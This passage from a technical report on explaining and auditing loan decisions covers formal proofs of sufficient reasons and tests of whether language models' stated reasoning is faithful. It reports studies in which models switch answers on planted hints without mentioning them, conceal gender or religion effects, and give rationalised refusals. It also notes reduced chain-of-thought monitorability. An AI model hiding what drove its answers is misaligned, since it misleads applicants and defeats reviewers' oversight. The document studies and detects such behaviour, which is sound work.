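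The usual reply is that complex models are often more accurate, which Krishna and colleagues give as the reason for the interest in post hoc explanations. The ERASER results are mixed on this point. DeYoung and colleagues tested two-stage models, which they regard as inherently faithful. The first stage selects passages, and the second predicts from those passages alone. The best two-stage models scored 0.920 on film reviews, while a model that read the whole text scored 0.970. On a fact-checking dataset they scored 0.877 against 0.870, so the restriction did not visibly lower the score. The comparison is rough because the models differed in other ways too. The selected passages are also an incomplete explanation, since they do not show why the first stage chose them.

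Another objection comes from a user study, cited by Krishna and colleagues, in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at detecting and correcting the models' mistakes. As Jacovi and Goldberg argued, interpretability is only a claim until somebody tests it. Even a bank that publishes its whole formula must decide how to divide the product term before it can rank the reasons in a letter.

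Rudin's position nevertheless seems right as a default for lending. The bank can train an interpretable model and a complex one on its own data and compare their accuracy. If the complex model prevents hardly any additional bad loans, the bank has little reason to take on the extra testing. The argument is weaker for medical scans, where the inputs are pixels and a readable formula may not exist.

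### A minimum set of tests

A bank that uses separate software to explain its model's decisions could require the following tests before launch and after every change to the model or the software.

| Test | Requirement | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | The same reasons in the same order across 20 runs with different random seeds | The reasons in the letter do not depend on chance |
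| Scrambled model | The reasons change when the tester changes the model's weights | The software responds to the model |
| Known reasons | Correct values for a small formula, and correct identification of several rules planted in copies of the real model | The software finds reasons of the kinds planted |
| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency | Better results than random lists of the same length, with at least two stated baselines | The listed inputs affect the score more than inputs chosen by chance |
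| Second explanation method | A person examines every file in the sample where the top reasons differ | Somebody has justified the choice of method |
| Realistic changes | On plausible files, changing the stated reasons changes the decision as the letter implies | The explanation holds for files like those the bank receives |

ROAR is not on the list because it tests a different model from the one in use. Large jumps in the explanation between similar files are a good way to choose cases for closer examination, but stability is not a pass-or-fail test.

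The bank can use the first three tests to reject explanation software, but they reveal little about any particular letter. The fourth and sixth tests check individual refusals, so the bank should run them on a random sample, such as the 300 refusals in its contract. These tests cover only the changes the tester tried. To claim that missed payments and high debt are a sufficient reason, meaning that they determine the decision on their own, the tester has to check every possible value of every input that the letter leaves out.

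## Proving that the stated reasons settle the decision

A tester can check by hand every file that shares the reasons in a refusal letter if the system uses only three inputs, but 300 yes/no inputs allow more possible files than there are atoms in the observable universe. For a system that large, she can have a solver, the program behind the ISO/IEC draft's formal methods, search for a file that keeps the stated reasons but gets a different decision. If the solver shows that no such file exists, it has proved that the reasons settle the decision.

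### Sufficient reasons and minimal changes

Let f(x) be the model's decision on the file x. A set of inputs S is a sufficient reason if f(x′) = f(x) for every possible file x′ that has the same values as x for the inputs in S. The whole file is always a sufficient reason, but it explains nothing. A sufficient reason is minimal if dropping any one of its inputs leaves a set that is no longer sufficient. Researchers also call a minimal sufficient reason an abductive explanation.

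The woman has missed payments (M), high debt (D) and short employment (E). M and D are a sufficient reason for refusal, because together they put the risk at 0.75 or more. M alone is not sufficient, since an applicant with only M scores 0.40. Applicants with only M and E score 0.45, and those with only D and E score 0.25. M and D are therefore her only minimal sufficient reason.

Other files have several minimal reasons. The bank approves an applicant whose only problem is short employment, and either of two facts guarantees that approval. With no missed payments the risk cannot exceed 0.25, and with low debt it cannot exceed 0.45. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) treats such alternatives as different justifications of the same prediction. A minimal reason is also not always the shortest one. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) give an example in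 which one input is a sufficient reason and the other two inputs together are another.

The counterpart of a sufficient reason is a contrastive explanation, a minimal set of changes that alters the decision. The refused woman has two, because changing M alone or D alone would get her the loan. The approved applicant has one, because the bank would refuse her only if both M and D changed. Every sufficient reason shares at least one input with every contrastive explanation. Otherwise, the changes could alter the decision while leaving the reason in place, so the reason would not be sufficient.

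### Freeing one input at a time

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) sets out the basic algorithm, which starts with every input fixed at the applicant's value. It frees one input and has the solver search for a file that gets a different decision. If none exists, the input stays free. Otherwise, the algorithm fixes it again and keeps it in the explanation.

| Input to free | What the solver may vary | Result | Consequence |
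|---|---|---|---|
| E | E | Lowest risk is 0.75, so no counterexample | E stays free |
| D | D and E | M alone scores 0.40, an approval | D stays in the reason |
| M | M and E | D alone scores 0.20, an approval | M stays in the reason |

One pass is enough because freeing more inputs only adds files for the solver to search. An input that the algorithm had to keep earlier therefore could not be freed later.

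The algorithm must keep the inputs it has already freed free while it tests the next one. For the approved applicant, freeing only M or only D never leads to a refusal, but freeing both does. Boumazouza and colleagues show that it is generally unsound to free several inputs together just because each passed a separate test. The order also matters, because freeing M first leaves "low debt" as the reason, while freeing D first leaves "no missed payments."

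A bank that already has a letter can skip the search. It needs one solver query to check whether the stated reasons are sufficient, and one more for each reason to check whether that reason is needed. A letter that listed all three of the woman's problems would pass the first check but fail the check on short employment, because the bank would have refused her even if she had been employed longer.

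### The case against Shapley values

Short employment is not part of any minimal sufficient reason for the refusal, yet its Shapley value is 0.05. Both results are correct because short employment raised the score from 0.75 to 0.80, which the Shapley value reflects, but did not change the decision, which is all that a sufficient reason explains.

The difference is small here, but it need not be. Suppose the bank used this formula:

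risk = 0.10 + 0.05M + 0.05D + 0.30MD + 0.30E

With the same limit of 0.50, this model makes the same decision as the original for all eight types of applicant, and the woman still scores 0.80. But her Shapley values are now 0.20 for missed payments, 0.20 for high debt and 0.30 for short employment. A letter that ranked reasons by Shapley value would put short employment first, even though short employment cannot change the decision for any applicant.

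Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, show that for some classifiers, Shapley values give more importance to inputs that are provably irrelevant to a prediction than to relevant ones. They count an input as relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) lists other ways the values can mislead, such as by giving a relevant input a value of zero. In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), Marques-Silva and Huang trace the problem to the averaging used to compute Shapley values, which includes sets of inputs that they think should not count.

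One could reply that the example above explains the wrong quantity. If the payoff is the decision (1 for refusal and 0 for approval), missed payments and high debt each get 0.5 under both formulas, and short employment gets 0.

This fixes the loan example but not every case. Suppose a bank refuses anyone who has missed payments or lacks a guarantor. An applicant has missed payments but has a guarantor, so the missed payments alone settle the refusal. If the reference is the average over the four possible types of applicant, equally weighted, the Shapley values for the decision are 0.375 for missed payments and −0.125 for the guarantor. It would be odd to list the guarantor among the reasons for this refusal, although a defender of Shapley values could say that its value is informative, because having a guarantor makes refusal less likely in general.

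Another objection is that the counterexamples are toy examples. Huang and Marques-Silva respond to this objection and the one about definitions in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023). In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they concede that their earlier approach of enumerating classifiers does not scale beyond a few inputs. One small example is enough to prove that Shapley values can mislead, but not to show how often they would with a real lender's model.

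"Refutation" therefore seems too strong a word for the criticism of Shapley values as a description of scores. The criticism does hold against using them alone to tell applicants why they were refused. A bank could use a solver to decide which reasons belong in the letter and Shapley values to rank them.

### Neural networks

Early work by Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva covered only tiny neural networks. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) describes these networks as having one hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons and distinguishing two handwritten digits. VeriX handles larger networks partly by weakening the guarantee, since the solver may change each free pixel by at most ε rather than to any possible value. VeriX also starts by freeing the pixels that least affect the model's confidence. This reduced the average explanation for digits to 181 pixels, compared with 294 when the order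 was random.

Each pixel that VeriX keeps comes with a counterexample, an altered image that the network classifies differently. The counterexamples showed that the digit network relied on the black background as well as the strokes, because white pixels in certain places would have changed its answer from "1" to "8," "5" or "2."

Wu and colleagues compared VeriX with Anchors, a faster method that finds nearly sufficient reasons by sampling. They took 100 digit images, left the explained part of each in place, and overlaid the rest with 1,000 other images in turn. With the Anchors explanations, the prediction stayed the same across all 1,000 overlays for only 37 of the 100 images. Bassan and colleagues found that Anchors gave sufficient reasons for 25% of digits, 17% of traffic signs and 3% of photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Anchors does not guarantee that its reasons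 are sufficient, and a bank that reported them as "the reasons that determined the decision" would usually have been wrong on these tests.

The proofs are expensive because the solver may need exponentially more time as a network grows. Later researchers have found several ways to save time:

- *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) presents VeriX+, which produces shorter explanations than VeriX in less time. In tests by Boumazouza and colleagues, it took between 14 and 185 seconds per image on four small networks.
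- Bassan and colleagues merge similar neurons into a smaller network, built so that any sufficient reason for it also holds for the original. This reduced the average time for traffic signs from 23,504 to 10,235 seconds, which is still almost three hours.
- De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, reuse work from one solver query in the next. They tested a network with 230,000 activations (the units that make it nonlinear) and 17.2 million parameters, the largest in this group of studies.
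- Boumazouza and colleagues use approximate bounds to free many pixels together while accounting for their combined effect. They applied this to a residual network, a deeper design on which exact methods ran out of time or memory.

| Work | Network | Largest change to a free pixel | Average time per image | Pixels in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Digits, two hidden layers of 10 neurons | 5% | 175 seconds | 181 of 784 |
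| Wu and colleagues | Traffic signs, small convolutional network | 0.5% | 854 seconds | 357 of 1,024 |
| De Palma and colleagues | Digits, 230,000 activations | 25% | 4 hours | 452 of 784 |
| Boumazouza and colleagues | CIFAR-10, residual network | 0.8% | 32 minutes for the main search | 783 of 1,024 |

The rows are not directly comparable, since the networks and the permitted changes differ. The figures from De Palma and colleagues are also averages over only three images. On CIFAR-10 photographs, their large network took more than seven hours per image.

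When the solver runs out of time on a pixel, the usual algorithm keeps that pixel in the explanation even though it may be irrelevant, so the explanation is still sufficient but may not be minimal. In the seven-hour runs, the solver found no counterexamples, so every pixel in those explanations was there because of a timeout. De Palma and colleagues propose separating the pixels with a known counterexample from those that remain undecided, so that readers can see which parts of the explanation the solver has confirmed. Their method took about 1.8 hours per photograph and found counterexamples for an average of 467 pixels, with 266 undecided.

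### What a proof leaves out

Nobody can read a list of 783 pixels as an explanation. An image can display them, but a loan letter with 60 reasons would be useless. In *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023) acknowledge that length is a drawback because people's cognitive capacity is limited. They study shorter explanations that settle the decision only with high probability. In the loan model, missed payments alone lead to refusal in half of the cases if the other inputs are equally likely to be yes or no. This probability depends on who applies, so a bank would need to justify its assumptions about applicants and the probability it accepts as high enough.

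Exact values can also make a reason narrower than necessary. The stated reason may be "debt of €41,237" when any debt above €35,000 would have settled the decision. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) gives algorithms for widening reasons in this way, and the wider reasons would probably be more useful to a reviewer.

The meaning of a proof depends on how much it allows the inputs to change. Bassan and colleagues found that raising the permitted change, ε, from 0.007 to 0.012 lengthened the average explanation of a digit from 59 to 219 pixels. Wu and colleagues found that one image of a "0" had no explanation when changes were limited to 1%, because no change that small could alter the answer. A provider could therefore shorten its explanations by choosing a smaller range. If a proof allows income to vary by only 5%, it does not show that income was irrelevant, since doubling it might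 have changed the decision.

Allowing every value avoids this difficulty but includes files that could not exist, such as a 19-year-old who has held the same job for 12 years. Wu and colleagues consider a guarantee that covers every value unnecessary and unrealistic. The result is still true, but an impossible counterexample can add an unneeded reason to the letter. The bank can prevent this by giving the solver rules about which files are possible. Suppose missed payments always counted as high debt. Then M = 1 with D = 0 could not occur, and missed payments alone would be a sufficient reason. If the rule had exceptions, the proof would be wrong for the applicants it didn't fit.

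The solver uses only the model and the rules it receives. If the missed payments belong to another customer with the same name, it will still prove that missed payments and high debt settle the refusal. It will do the same if the 0.50 limit is unfair or the model has learned a discriminatory rule. VeriX likewise explains a network's predictions whether or not they are correct.

A proof can help uncover discrimination. If the stated reasons omit the applicant's neighbourhood and the proof allows it to take any value, changing the neighbourhood could not have altered the decision. A lender could not defeat this check by making the model behave differently on artificial files, because the solver also covers realistic ones. But the proof requires access to the model itself, so it is impossible when a provider only lets users submit files and receive scores.

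### When to use a solver

The method suits credit scorecards particularly well. If increasing an input can only raise the risk or only lower it, the tester can check a refusal without searching. She keeps the stated reasons fixed, sets every other input to its most favourable value and runs the model once. If the result is still a refusal, no other values of those inputs would change it. A lender with 300 inputs of this kind could find a minimal sufficient reason in 300 runs, which is few enough to do for every letter.

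Decision trees are also easy to handle. Random forests, which combine many trees, are hard in the worst case, but solvers can often explain their decisions in practice. A bank should try the solver on a sample of its own refusals before promising a proof for each one. If the bank uses a small neural network, it might prove the reasons for the 300 refusals in its contract and rely on perturbation tests for the rest.

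For large image models and language models, the perturbation tests remain the practical choice. A clinic, for example, cannot wait seven hours for an explanation that covers most of the scan. With any model, if the solver runs out of time before proving that the stated reasons are sufficient, the bank should record them as unproved and have a person examine the file.

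## Testing the explanations that language models give of their own answers

Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a language model that reads the whole application as text. The model answers "refuse" and adds an explanation that the applicant's missed payments and high debt outweigh her steady income. This explanation is more output from the same model and may not reflect what produced the answer, so the bank has to test it separately.

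Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) give an example from simple arithmetic in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. Researchers traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size, working alongside a more exact calculation. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

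Few testers can trace a model's calculations like this. Most change part of the model's input, then check whether its answer and its stated reasons change together.

### Inserting a hint

The most common test plants an influence and checks whether the reasons mention it:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
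4. Count how many of those come with reasons that mention the hint.

disclosure rate = switched answers whose reasons mention the hint / all switched answers

Turpin and colleagues used an early version of this test in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered the options in multiple-choice questions so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the order of the options and gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers.

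In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues added six types of hint to exam questions and checked whether reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, mentioned the hints they used. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so reviewers should not assume that a long explanation is honest.

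Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models whose weights are publicly available. He used 498 questions and found 10,276 cases in which a written hint had switched the answer. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not do reliably better. The rates also depended on the type of hint and on who judged whether the reasons disclosed it:

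| Hint | Disclosure rate, judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosure rate, judged by keywords and a panel of models |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag gives this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody got this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

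The second method counted any matching phrase, such as "the professor believes," as disclosure and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three language models. Claude, by contrast, had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint or only mentioned it. This difference probably explains much of the gap for the professor hint.

Young found a disclosure rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. To explain the difference, he suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his judge used a broader definition of disclosure. A provider that advertises a disclosure rate should therefore supply the wording of the hints and the instructions to the judge.

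In Claude's judgement, the two hints with the lowest rates are also the most similar to what a real loan file might contain. A branch manager may have written "I'd turn this one down" in the notes, or the file may record an earlier refusal by the same model.

Whether a reviewer finds the disclosure also depends on where they look. Many reasoning models produce a long "thinking" text and then a short answer for the user. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found hints mentioned in about 87.5% of the thinking texts but only 28.6% of the answers. The figures for GPT-OSS-120B were 93% and 0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in 55.4% of 10,506 such cases only the thinking text mentioned the hint, and in 11.8% neither text did. The bank should test only the answer if that is all its reviewers see.

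### Answers that would have changed anyway

Language models can give different answers to the same question on different runs, so some of the changed answers in a hint test have nothing to do with the hint. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 difficult science questions without any hint (*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, 2025). Of the 52 questions it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. If the second run had included a hint to the right answer, a tester would have counted those 16 as cases of undisclosed influence.

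Suppose the bank's tester takes 400 applications that the model approved. She adds a note to each one that the branch manager would refuse it, and the model now refuses 100. The reasons mention the manager in 30 of these refusals, which gives a disclosure rate of 30%. She then runs the original 400 applications again without the note, and the model refuses 20. About 20 of the 100 refusals would therefore have happened anyway:

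corrected disclosure rate = 30 / (100 − 20) = 37.5%

This assumes that the manager never comes up in the reasons for a chance refusal. If he came up in 6 of those 20, the corrected rate would be 24/80, which is 30% again.

The correction is larger when the hint has a weaker effect. If the note had led to only 40 refusals, and 12 of them had mentioned the manager, the correction would raise the rate from 12/40 (30%) to 12/20 (60%). The tester should therefore report all the counts. For a stricter comparison, she could add an irrelevant sentence to the files in the second run, because any extra text can change a model's answer.

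Young used settings that reduce random variation, but his formula does not subtract answers that switched by chance, so his rates may be somewhat too low. METR notes that Anthropic, which makes Claude, corrected for guessing in its later work but assumed that every option was equally likely. A model that can rule out two of four options will guess the right one more than a quarter of the time.

### Changing a fact in the file

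A planted hint is artificial, and the bank will care more about the facts in ordinary applications. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to compare two candidates for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character but never gender.

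Their method compares two numbers for each concept in a question, such as gender or age:

effect = average difference between the model's answers before and after a change to the concept

mention = share of explanations that present the concept as an influence

They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. If changing an applicant's name raised her chance of approval from 50% to 80%, the effect would be 0.19. The faithfulness score is the correlation between each concept's effect and how often the explanations mention it. It is close to 1 if the explanations mention the influential concepts often and the others rarely.

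On 30 questions from medical licensing exams, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. The ranking means little because the sample was small and the uncertainty large (the 90% interval for Claude ran from 0.01 to 0.59). Single questions are more informative, such as one about a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, 0.32, but no explanation mentioned it. Every explanation mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07, so a doctor checking the stated reasons would have looked at the wrong evidence.

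The model with the better score can also have the worse fault. On questions designed to reveal social bias, GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4o (0.75 against 0.56), but its explanations more often concealed a social bias. GPT-4o's explanations more often concealed what Matton and colleagues take to be an effect of safety training. GPT-4o declined to choose between a rich man and a poor one, and gave the ambiguity of the question as its reason. When the researchers removed the men's wealth from the question, it often did choose, although the question was no clearer.

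Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, applied the idea to loans, using seven models and 2,500 synthetic applications. A language model proposed concepts that might affect the decisions and wrote two versions of each application, for example with and without a sentence about the applicant's religion. The researchers then looked for concepts that changed decisions but appeared in the models' stated reasons in no more than 30% of the changed cases.

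Five of the seven models favoured women by about two or three percentage points without citing gender. Two favoured applications written in a formal tone. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the changed decisions. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it justified the refusal by the debt-to-income ratio and the approval by good credit that outweighed the same ratio. A reviewer who read only one of these explanations would have found nothing wrong with it.

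This paired design has a built-in check for chance, since random changes should go equally often in both directions. Suppose the bank tests 1,000 pairs. In 50 of them the model approves only the version with the formal tone, and in 20 only the other version. McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues use, gives (50 − 20)² / (50 + 20) = 12.9. Chance alone would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so tone very probably matters. (A bank that tests many concepts needs a stricter limit, because some will pass by luck.)

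The disclosure rate still needs correcting. If 20 of the changes in each direction are random, tone caused only 30 of the 70 changed decisions, so a model that disclosed the influence every time would have a rate of 43%. The 30% cut-off can also cause a bank to overlook undisclosed influence. A concept cited in the reasons for 40% of changed decisions does not count as undisclosed, although reviewers would see no sign of it in the other 60%. A bank should look at the corrected rate itself instead of relying on the cut-off.

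Arcuschin and colleagues tested their method by giving a model secret instructions to favour certain applicants. The method found 85% of these planted biases and never flagged a bias that the model stated openly. But it can find only the concepts that somebody proposes, and it does not determine whether an undisclosed influence is unfair.

### Editing the chain of thought

When a model writes its reasoning before its answer, a tester can alter the reasoning and have the model continue from there. If the answer never changes, it did not depend on the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023, cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing it. They found that answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* calls their measure a proxy for faithfulness, which is fair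 because a model can depend on reasoning that leaves out something important.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports a test of whether 16 newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, relied on their written reasoning when they judged the sentiment of short texts and solved school mathematics problems. The researchers removed one sentence of the reasoning at a time, presented each sentence alone, and shuffled the sentences. In general-purpose models, removing a sentence changed the answer less than 18% of the time, and the paper calls such reasoning decorative. Models trained to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, relied more on what they had written. The test costs one or two dollars per model and task.

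"Decorative" may be too harsh a word. In the earlier example, the applicant's low debt and clean payment record would each guarantee approval. If the tester deletes the sentence about debt, the payment record still leads to approval, even though both sentences gave a true reason. The tester can reduce this problem by removing all the reasoning at once.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, took chains of thought that had failed the hint test and replaced each one with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. Where the answer changed, the chain of thought had affected it despite leaving out the hint.

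### Predicting other answers

A tester can also measure simulatability, the property from the ISO/IEC specification, by asking people to predict the model's answers to altered questions, a version researchers call counterfactual simulatability. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives an example in which a user asks whether dolphins swim, and the model answers yes because all aquatic animals swim. The user would then expect the model to answer yes for starfish. If it answers no, the explanation has misled her about the model, even though the answer about dolphins was correct.

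*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposes two measures of an explanation, precision and generality. Precision is how often the predictions people draw from the explanation match the model's answers. People may decline to predict when the explanation gives them no basis for a prediction, and those cases do not count against precision. Generality is how well the explanation applies to different inputs.

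The loan formula shows that a more precise explanation can cover fewer cases. If the explanation for the woman with all three problems is "missed payments," a reader would predict a refusal for the three other types of applicant with missed payments. Only one of them is refused, so precision is 1/3. If the explanation is "missed payments and high debt," the reader would predict a refusal for only one other type. That prediction is correct, so precision is 1.

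The tester should also measure how well people predict the model's decisions without the explanation, because an experienced lender may guess most of them anyway. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) compares people's predictions before and after they see the explanation. Testing by prediction works best for decisions such as "approve" or "refuse," because nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary, however good the explanation is.

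An explanation can help readers predict a model's decisions accurately and still leave out some of the reasons for them. For example, if a model slightly favours formal writing, readers could predict nearly all its decisions from income and debt and never learn that tone has an effect.

### Measurements inside the model

Someone with access to a model's weights can compare its stated reasons with what happens inside it. The logit lens translates the model's intermediate calculations into the words it would produce if it stopped there. Zaman and Srivastava applied this technique to chains of thought that never mentioned a hint about a Stanford professor. Words related to the hint still appeared inside the model, often near the word "answer," after words such as "however," or at the start of a numbered step. This shows that the information was present, but not that it affected the answer.

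To measure its effect, they used causal mediation analysis, which separates two routes by which a hint can raise the probability of the hinted answer:

direct effect = p(hint, original reasoning) − p(no hint, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(no hint, reasoning written with the hint) − p(no hint, original reasoning)

Suppose a model refuses an application with probability 0.10 when it sees no note from a manager and is given the reasoning it wrote without one. Adding the note but keeping that reasoning raises the probability to 0.30, a direct effect of 0.20. Removing the note but inserting the reasoning the model wrote after reading it raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.25, an indirect effect of 0.15. Part of the manager's influence then passes through the reasoning, perhaps through more emphasis on the applicant's debts, even if the reasoning never mentions the manager.

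For the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found a nonzero indirect effect on every task and for every small model they tested. When a data tag revealed the answer, the direct effect was generally larger, which fits the suspicion that the model wrote its reasons to suit an answer it already had.

These measurements could help a bank if the provider carried them out. The provider might find that an applicant's religion affects the calculation even though no explanation mentions it. But each technique has its own assumptions, and METR points out that the results usually can't be checked against an independent record of what the model computed.

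### Does a chain of thought count as an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought should not count as an explanation of a model's answer without further verification. They require the stated steps to be sound, to affect the answer, and to include everything relevant that affected it. Many researchers are less demanding. Of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought, 244 treated it as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of the 42 on medical AI. Barez and colleagues would still use chains of thought for communication, since a doctor can at least check the stated steps against her own knowledge.

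Zaman and Srivastava reply that leaving something out is different from misreporting it, because any short text about a huge calculation must omit most of it. They tested this by sampling the same question repeatedly. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 chains of thought mentioned it approached 90% for one small model but stayed below 50% for two others. With the data tag, the chance hardly rose with repeated sampling for any of these models. The argument has some force for the professor hint, but it does little to help an applicant who receives only one letter. A bank could still use the idea by running a disputed file 16 times and giving the reviewer every reason that appears.

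METR defends chains of thought on different grounds, arguing that they can be informative without being complete. Its researchers gave models clues too complicated to use without written reasoning, such as a sum hidden in a software log. They found only three runs out of 21,272 in which the chain of thought plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. Another language model, which saw the reasoning but not the clue, correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that did not. However, the prompts strongly encouraged the models to use the clues, which may have made the clues easier to spot.

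Even with these error rates, most of the detector's alarms would be false if the behaviour were rare. If 100 of 10,000 decisions involved an improper influence, the detector would catch about 99 of them and raise about 376 false alarms.

Models' explanations also have problems on ordinary questions without hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), people confirmed illogical shortcuts in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning on 13 of 69 questions with its extended thinking mode off and on 5 of 114 with it on. They confirmed such shortcuts in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on 2 of 172 questions.

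The two sides disagree less about lending than their titles suggest. METR accepts that a chain of thought may reveal nothing about simple influences, such as when a model takes protected characteristics into account while reviewing a résumé. A model can react to a name or a religion without writing out any steps. Barez and colleagues therefore have the better argument about loan decisions. If the bank used a model to trace suspected fraud through 200 transactions, an investigator could probably learn a good deal from the written steps about how the model reached its conclusion.

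Chains of thought can also become more or less informative from one model to the next. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that chain-of-thought monitorability was substantially lower in GPT-6 Astra than in its earlier models.

### What the bank can test, and what to tell the reviewer

The bank can insert hints, change facts and ask people to predict decisions without access to the model's internals, because these tests only require it to submit files and read the results. To edit the chain of thought, the bank also needs a provider that lets customers see the reasoning and supply their own version. The bank depends on the provider for measurements of the model's internals.

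The most useful of these for a lender is probably the paired test on realistic applications. It should cover legally protected characteristics and anything else that could improperly influence the model's decision, such as a manager's note or the applicant's writing style.

A person should check some of the judgements about what the reasons mention. The language model that Zaman and Srivastava used as a judge agreed with their labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the disclosures it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. High agreement is easy to achieve when disclosures are rare, because a judge that never reports any will usually be right.

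The bank could avoid much of this testing by letting the formula decide and using the language model only to put the formula's reasons into plain English. A tester could then check every letter against the formula. If the language model makes the decision, the bank should not copy the model's stated reasons into a refusal letter unless it has tested them against the decision, especially where the law requires the true principal reasons.

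The reviewer's screen should not present untested reasons under the heading "Why the model refused this application." A better heading would be "Reasons written by the model (may be incomplete)," followed by the results of the bank's own tests. With the figures from the manager example, the notice could read:

*The language model that proposed this refusal also wrote these reasons. They may leave out something that affected the decision. In our last test, a manager's note caused about 80 refusals, and the reasons mentioned the note in about 30 of them. Check the file notes and bank statements before you decide.*

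The notice tells the reviewer what to check, but a busy reviewer may stop reading it after the first week.

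## Testing whether reviewers catch wrong decisions

A warning on the screen is only useful if it helps the reviewer catch more wrong decisions. The EDPS (2025), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, defines effective oversight as human involvement with a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes," such as preventing harm or promoting fairness. A bank can measure this by giving its reviewers files for which it already knows the right decision, including some that the model got wrong.

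### Setting up the trial

The bank can plant errors in past applications, using the kinds of errors found in its own records. One file might contain another customer's missed payments, and another a debt that the applicant has already repaid. In a third, the model might approve a loan even though the payslips show that the applicant's job has ended. Each error has to be detectable from information the reviewer normally looks at.

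Senior lenders should judge the files beforehand without seeing the intended answers. A file they disagree about can't be used to tell whether a reviewer was wrong. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes a similar check for a simulation in which doctors treated intensive-care patients with sepsis and received safe or unsafe advice from an AI. Doctors who tested the six cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the ratings of the advice as safe or unsafe. The simulation was realistic. Each doctor examined a mannequin and reviewed the patient's data before a "nurse" asked for a prescription.

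The trial should use the bank's actual reviewers, working at their usual speed. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Giving them a whole afternoon would have taught the researchers little about how people oversee such a system under time pressure.

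The bank then assigns reviewers at random to different versions of the screen:

| Group | What the reviewer sees | What the bank learns |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | The file | How well reviewers decide on their own |
| AI alone | The file and the model's decision | How the model's decision affects them |
| AI with explanation | The same, with the stated reasons | What the explanation adds |
| AI with faulty explanation | The same, with shuffled reasons | Whether reviewers use what the explanation says |

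The bank also needs to know how accurate the model would be with no reviewer at all, which it can calculate from the files.

The last group is optional. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* is the source of the idea. It shuffled the inputs and their contributions in 10 cases and had experts confirm that none of the results was plausible by accident. It didn't tell the doctors that the explanations were faulty. If the bank's reviewers did just as well with shuffled reasons, the content of the real reasons would not be helping them.

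Every group that sees the model's decisions needs to see some wrong ones. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, a limitation noted in the paper. Anything that makes people agree with correct advice, including automation bias, will improve their accuracy, so such a trial cannot show whether explanations help people catch errors.

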